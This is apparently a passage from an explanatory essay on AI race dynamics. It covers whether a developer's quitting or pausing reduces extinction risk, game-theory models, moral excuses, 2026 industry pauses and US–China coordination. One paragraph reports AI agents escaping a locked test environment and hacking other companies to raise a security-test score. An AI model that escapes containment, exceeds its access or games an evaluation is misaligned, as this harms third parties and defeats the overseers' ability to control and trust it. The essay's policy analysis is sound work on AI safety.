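1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 22.6 percent

If one of them leaves, it falls to

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5 percent

People are still in great danger, but the developer that left has reduced expected deaths by about 330 million, so the claim that quitting saves nobody is false under this arrangement.

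In the second case, all five developers use the same training methods, and there is a 5 percent chance that those methods produce lethal systems. Either all five revolvers are loaded or none is. The total risk therefore stays at 5 percent until the last developer leaves.

The risk is probably partly shared and partly specific to each developer. If each developer's 5 percent consisted of about three points of shared risk and two points of its own, the total risk would be 12.3 percent with five developers and 10.5 percent with four.

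The third case is a race in which only the first developer to succeed matters, perhaps because its system prevents anyone from building another. Suppose a careful developer would launch with a 3 percent risk and has a 40 percent chance of winning, while its rivals would launch with an 8 percent risk. The total risk is

0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 8% = 6 percent

If the careful developer quits, a rival is certain to win and the risk rises to 8 percent. Here quitting makes everyone less safe. But a strong competitor may also make the others hurry. If its presence raises its own risk to 5 percent and its rivals' to 10 percent, the total is

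0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 10% = 8 percent

Staying in the race then achieves nothing. The careful developer's 40 percent chance of replacing a launch that is five points more dangerous lowers the risk by two points, but the extra hurry raises it by two points. A smaller company with a 10 percent chance of winning does harm by staying if it adds more than half a point to everyone's risk.

Anthropic's strategy depends on this calculation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the company set out to lower the risk from the whole industry by making others copy its safety practices, which he calls a "race to the top". When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in it. If Anthropic's example cut the rivals' risk from 8 to 7 percent without speeding anyone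 up, the total would fall from 6 to 5.4 percent.

Amodei also admits that although leading makes the race to the top work better, it "accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because he finds even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. That is a good reason for Anthropic to give up some of its lead, though it doesn't show that the company should close. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals or how much safer it makes them, so we don't know whether its overall effect is good or bad.

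### What a race does to safety

The best-known model of such a race is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is

score = capability − safety

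The team with the highest score wins. The outcome is worth 1 to a team if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus a quantity called "enmity" if a rival wins safely. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.8, the runner-up can win by choosing just under 0.5. That is worth almost 0.5 to the runner-up, while losing is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it takes the risk. If the leader chooses 0.6, the runner-up would have to go down to 0.3 to win, and losing is also worth 0.3, so it has no reason to try. The leader therefore settles at 0.6 and runs a 40 percent risk of disaster. In general,

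winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. A narrow lead or bitter rivals make the winner careless.

The table gives the average risk of disaster when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 4. The figures are calculated from the model's formulas.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability, enmity 1 | Everybody knows, enmity 0.5 | Everybody knows, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
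| 2 | 0% | 12% | 23% |
| 4 | 0% | 22% | 39% |
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 44% | 65% |

Adding more teams makes a disaster more likely because the two best are then usually closer in capability. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing about rivals also raises the risk. A team that knows it is just behind can see exactly how small a cut in safety would put it in front, while a team that knows nothing about capabilities gains only a slightly better chance of winning from a small cut.

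If one of five teams leaves the race at an enmity of 1, the average risk falls from 45 to 39 percent, but only because of the cases where the runner-up leaves. In those cases, the average risk falls to 14 percent because the leader no longer has a close rival. If one of the bottom three leaves, the risk doesn't change. If the leader leaves, the next two teams are on average just as close together, so the average risk stays at 45 percent. Anthropic's complaint that a pause would only change the front-runner fits that last case. Under the same model, a company in second place has a strong reason to drop out.

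The model is highly simplified, since teams choose their level of safety once, never see the consequences of earlier systems and can't make agreements. Some evidence from people is still consistent with it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human participants in a game developed AI less safely when they fell behind. If company heads behave like the participants, a leader that pulls further ahead may make its rivals more reckless, although in the model a wide lead makes the winner safer.

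Enmity is the easiest part of the formula to change by contract. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to include a promise by developers to give away much of any enormous profits they make. If losing companies and their countries could count on a share, they would have less reason to cut safety to win.

Even without any enmity, a larger number of developers can be dangerous because people make honest mistakes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious of them may decide the outcome. This is known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a system is in fact lethal and each of five developers has an independent 10 percent chance of judging it safe. The chance that at least one launches it is

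1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent

With four developers it is 34 percent, so a developer that distrusts its own judgement has a reason to leave even if its rivals are no better.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, no matter what the other does, but both are worse off if they both defect than if neither does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI because everyone may be safer if all slow down, but a company or country that slows down alone risks defeat.

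That description also fits a stag hunt, which is a more hopeful game. Two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts. Either can leave to catch a hare alone, and the one who stays then gets nothing. A hunter who expects the other to leave should leave too, but one who trusts the other to stay has no reason to, because a share of the stag is better than a hare.

The difference lies in what a developer would do if all its rivals really had slowed down. Suppose two developers can each race or be careful. Surviving is worth 100 to each if neither races. If only one races, survival is worth 120 to that developer and 60 to the other. If both race, each has an equal chance of 120 or 60, an average of 90. Extinction is worth 0. The table multiplies these values by the chance of survival at three levels of risk.

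| Extinction risk if neither, one or both race | Both careful | Racing against a careful rival | Careful against a racing rival | Both race | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10%, 15% | 95 | 108 | 54 | 76.5 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 5%, 25%, 35% | 95 | 90 | 45 | 58.5 | stag hunt |
| 5%, 50%, 70% | 95 | 60 | 30 | 27 | careful is always better |

The prizes are the same in every row, and only the danger of racing changes. In the first row, a developer should race even against a careful rival (108 is more than 95). In the second, it should be careful if its rival is careful, but race if its rival races. In the third, it should be careful even if its rival races, because a second racer makes disaster so much more likely.

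With these prizes, the dilemma ends once a lone racer runs a risk above about 21 percent:

1 − 95 ÷ 120 ≈ 21 percent

If winning were worth only 105, the situation would stop being a prisoner's dilemma once racing carried about a 10 percent chance of extinction. A company head who believes the chance is one in four and still calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma must think beating the competition is worth an enormous amount.

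Katja Grace of AI Impacts made this case in a 2023 essay for Time magazine. She compared AI to riches on the far side of thin ice. A crowd could reach them by stepping carefully, but anyone who sprints to get there first may send everyone through the ice. Moving slowly can then be the best choice for each person, and calling the situation an arms race makes people run when they had no reason to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also dispute that racing is the best choice whatever opponents do. They argue that people may overestimate the benefits of winning and that one country's racing makes others more likely to race.

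Developers' statements don't settle whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic expects that it would slow or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, which is how a player in a stag hunt behaves. In the same report, it warns that the incentive to quietly break an agreement is "enormous" because whoever continues could inherit the lead, which sounds like a prisoner's dilemma. Perhaps Anthropic means that it would cooperate if others did but its rivals would not, though each rival may believe the same of itself.

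Trust can solve a stag hunt. In the second row of the table, let q be the chance that the rival is careful. Being careful is the better choice if

95q + 45(1 − q) > 90q + 58.5(1 − q)

which holds when q is above 73 percent. A developer doesn't need to admire its rivals to reach that figure if it can check what they are doing. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented under the employees' letter that he signed partly to create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. In a stag hunt that is useful even before anyone signs an agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would take penalties or the threat of retaliation as well.

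*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows why secrecy makes agreements fragile. In its model, firms' research creates a shared risk of disaster, and rivals see a firm's progress only after it deploys the result. The longer that lag, the bigger the lead a firm can build by cheating before anyone responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat. Knowledge of rivals therefore helps keep an agreement, although it is harmful in Armstrong and colleagues' race. It would be better for developers to agree on limits before they share information about how far ahead they are.

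### "If I don't, someone else will"

Critics also reply on moral grounds that a hired killer can't excuse himself by saying the client would have hired somebody else.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined 100 villagers, each with a bowl of 100 beans for lunch, and 100 armed bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch. The following week, every bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers are just as hungry as before, but each bandit can now say that nobody would notice the difference he made. Glover rejected this defence because each bandit has still taken a hundredth of 100 lunches, which adds up to one lunch.

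Glover's answer applies well when the revolvers are independent, because each developer adds about four percentage points to the total risk even if the others add theirs too. The answer also applies to a single engineer among thousands, whose contribution to the risk may be too small to notice but isn't zero.

The answer is less useful when all developers share one flaw, since the danger is then the same whether or not a given company takes part. In 1984, Parfit discussed a similar case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that he would have died anyway. If that were a good excuse, neither murderer would have done wrong, so Parfit held that people can act wrongly by belonging to a group that together does harm. By that reasoning, if five companies' systems all carry the same lethal flaw, none of the companies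 can excuse itself by pointing to the other four.

A careful developer can make a better argument than the bandits by saying that its presence lowers the risk, as in the race where quitting raises the total from 6 to 8 percent. But it can't also claim that its presence makes no difference, because if the race would go the same way without it, its safety work can't be changing much either.

The better argument also has a moral limit. A stranger who is certain to have one of two guns fired at him would prefer the one with three rounds in 100 chambers to the one with eight, but he would still want to know whether the man holding the safer gun had tried to get both taken away. If Anyone Builds It complains that developers who cite Chinese competition don't behave like people who find both outcomes horrible, since such people would at least have raised the idea of a treaty. That complaint was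 fair in 2025. By autumn 2026, Anthropic had publicly asked for a coordinated way to pause, and the heads or chief scientists of several companies had signed the employees' letter. Critics can now ask how hard these companies are trying and what they do in the meantime.

### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic's June report was the first time a frontier developer explicitly called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios. OpenAI took a different position the same week, saying that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab" (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*). The two positions are compatible, but OpenAI's could become an excuse for waiting until governments act.

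In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a security test. OpenAI then paused some of its model development. By September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

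In their July letter, the employees ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for pacing "automated AI development", meaning AI that does the work of AI researchers. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, so the letter is more modest than its reception suggests. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, went further in his own comment: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Building the tools early makes sense, because an agreement that nobody can check would be hard to reach quickly.

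In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed a plan in three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The first step was the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. Amodei wrote that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much. He argued that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

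In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic, acting alone, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls this "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build AI safely.

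Anthropic will also try a waiting period to slow the loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Forecasters have estimated how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives the figures of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model of AI progress.

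| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day waiting period | full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
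| 60–90-day waiting period | automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day waiting period | superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The estimates for waiting periods assume that developers apply the waits to one model after another. All the figures depend on one group's model, which Lifland says gives very uncertain results and somewhat underestimates the effect of the training delay.

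A six-week delay gains only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff and existing models can keep finding better methods, which the next training run will use. Waiting periods are less effective for a similar reason, since researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The small gain is therefore weak evidence that acting alone is useless, because a joint delay that stopped only pretraining would lose time in much the same way.

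It also measures something other than Anthropic's main goal, which was to gain time to protect and align one particular model. If thieves would otherwise have stolen that model's weights, six weeks of security work could matter far more than two days on the calendar. Outsiders will need evidence of what changed in those weeks to judge that.

The measures fall well short of gaining the "extra year or two" that Amodei mentions. Gould and Bostock estimate that even a legally required 60-day wait would gain only about four months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but revised this to 85 after reading about the 14 days. "You need to stop the car!" he writes. The comparison is fair if nobody can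 see the edge. Amodei presumably thinks that evaluators and better research will thin the fog, in which case slowing down gives the driver time to use what he sees.

The delay counts against the strongest version of the claim that companies can't act alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back some of their work without a treaty, and Amodei is still Anthropic's CEO. But Russell's claim was about disarming, which is a much bigger step than a six-week delay.

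An agreement that holds every company to the same speed also favours the leader, because it preserves the current order. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the call to slow down came from the company that was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. Slowing down may still be a good idea, and Altman and Musk, who run two of the trailing companies, responded favourably. But the leader's interest in the outcome is a good reason for somebody else to set the rules.

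### China

Fear of China is the main reason Americans give for not slowing AI development alone. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. If every American developer paused for a year, that could erase the lead.

That calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep moving at the same speed. The blog post *America First* suggests that they might not, because some of their progress may depend on the public abilities of American models. The post calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release builds on American work. Anthropic gives the idea some support in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, which complains that "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, help Chinese developers stay close behind. If so, American companies that released new abilities more slowly would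 also slow their followers. The American companies would then lose less of their lead than the simple subtraction implies, though Chinese developers would still make progress of their own.

Amodei's other answer is to widen the lead through export controls on chips, then use part of it for safety work. Anthropic's leadership paper argues that tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A larger lead would let American developers be more careful, as it does for the winner in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But export controls could also raise enmity, and the model gives no reason to assume that they would increase the lead more than the enmity. If both doubled, the winner's level of safety in the model would not change.

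The US and Chinese governments have begun talks. In September 2026, around a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed this. A hotline would not limit how fast anyone builds AI, but it could stop a runaway system from being mistaken for an attack, and officials who use it may come to trust each other more.

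### When a pause backfires

Bostrom warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good", for example if a pause comes too early or never ends. Anthropic adds that the least cautious developers may catch up during a slowdown, or a bad actor may use it to jump ahead in secret.

Critics answer that the dangers from rivals are reasons for everyone to stop together. If one person puts down a revolver and four others will still fire theirs, the sensible response is to collect all five. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that most people who discuss pausing AI want a mutual pause, and quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which asks for a treaty that China would also sign. However, even a joint pause can go wrong in some ways.

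| How a pause can backfire | If one developer stops | If all stop under a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Less careful rivals take the lead | likely if they are close behind | prevented while the treaty holds |
| Somebody continues in secret | open rivals matter more | a serious danger, because a cheat faces no competition |
| Better chips and algorithms cause a jump afterwards | rivals use them at once | depends on whether the treaty covers them |
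| The pause comes too early | the developer can restart | all parties may have to agree to restart |
| The pause never ends | unlikely, because rivals continue | possible |

The critics' answer works for the first row, which developers cite most, but much less well for the last two, where a joint halt may do more harm than a single company's mistake.

Supporters of a joint halt also need a way to catch cheats. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that rules for checking nuclear missiles took decades to build. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China and centred on verification, that would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research. It would let people keep using today's safe AI systems. Limits on large training runs are presumably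 easier to check than limits on research, because research can be done on a whiteboard. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, supports pacing but commented under the employees' letter that it works only if countries do it together, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

Until there is such a treaty, a developer still has to decide whether to stop before the others do, and the principle that everyone should stop doesn't settle this. A developer that continues can reasonably say that it is waiting for the others, but the others can say the same, and if they all wait, none of them will stop.

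Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. The AI Futures Project wants a slowdown of many years, which would require an agreement because no American lead is that long. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's plan would delay superintelligence until 2040.

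In a stag hunt, this opening move could work, because a rival that sees the United States stop has less to fear from stopping too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would keep going and use the pause to catch up. The United States would lose part of its lead finding out which game it was in, and it would find out only if it could see what China was doing. If its lead is six to 12 months, a three-month pause would leave three to nine months, even if Chinese developers never slowed down.
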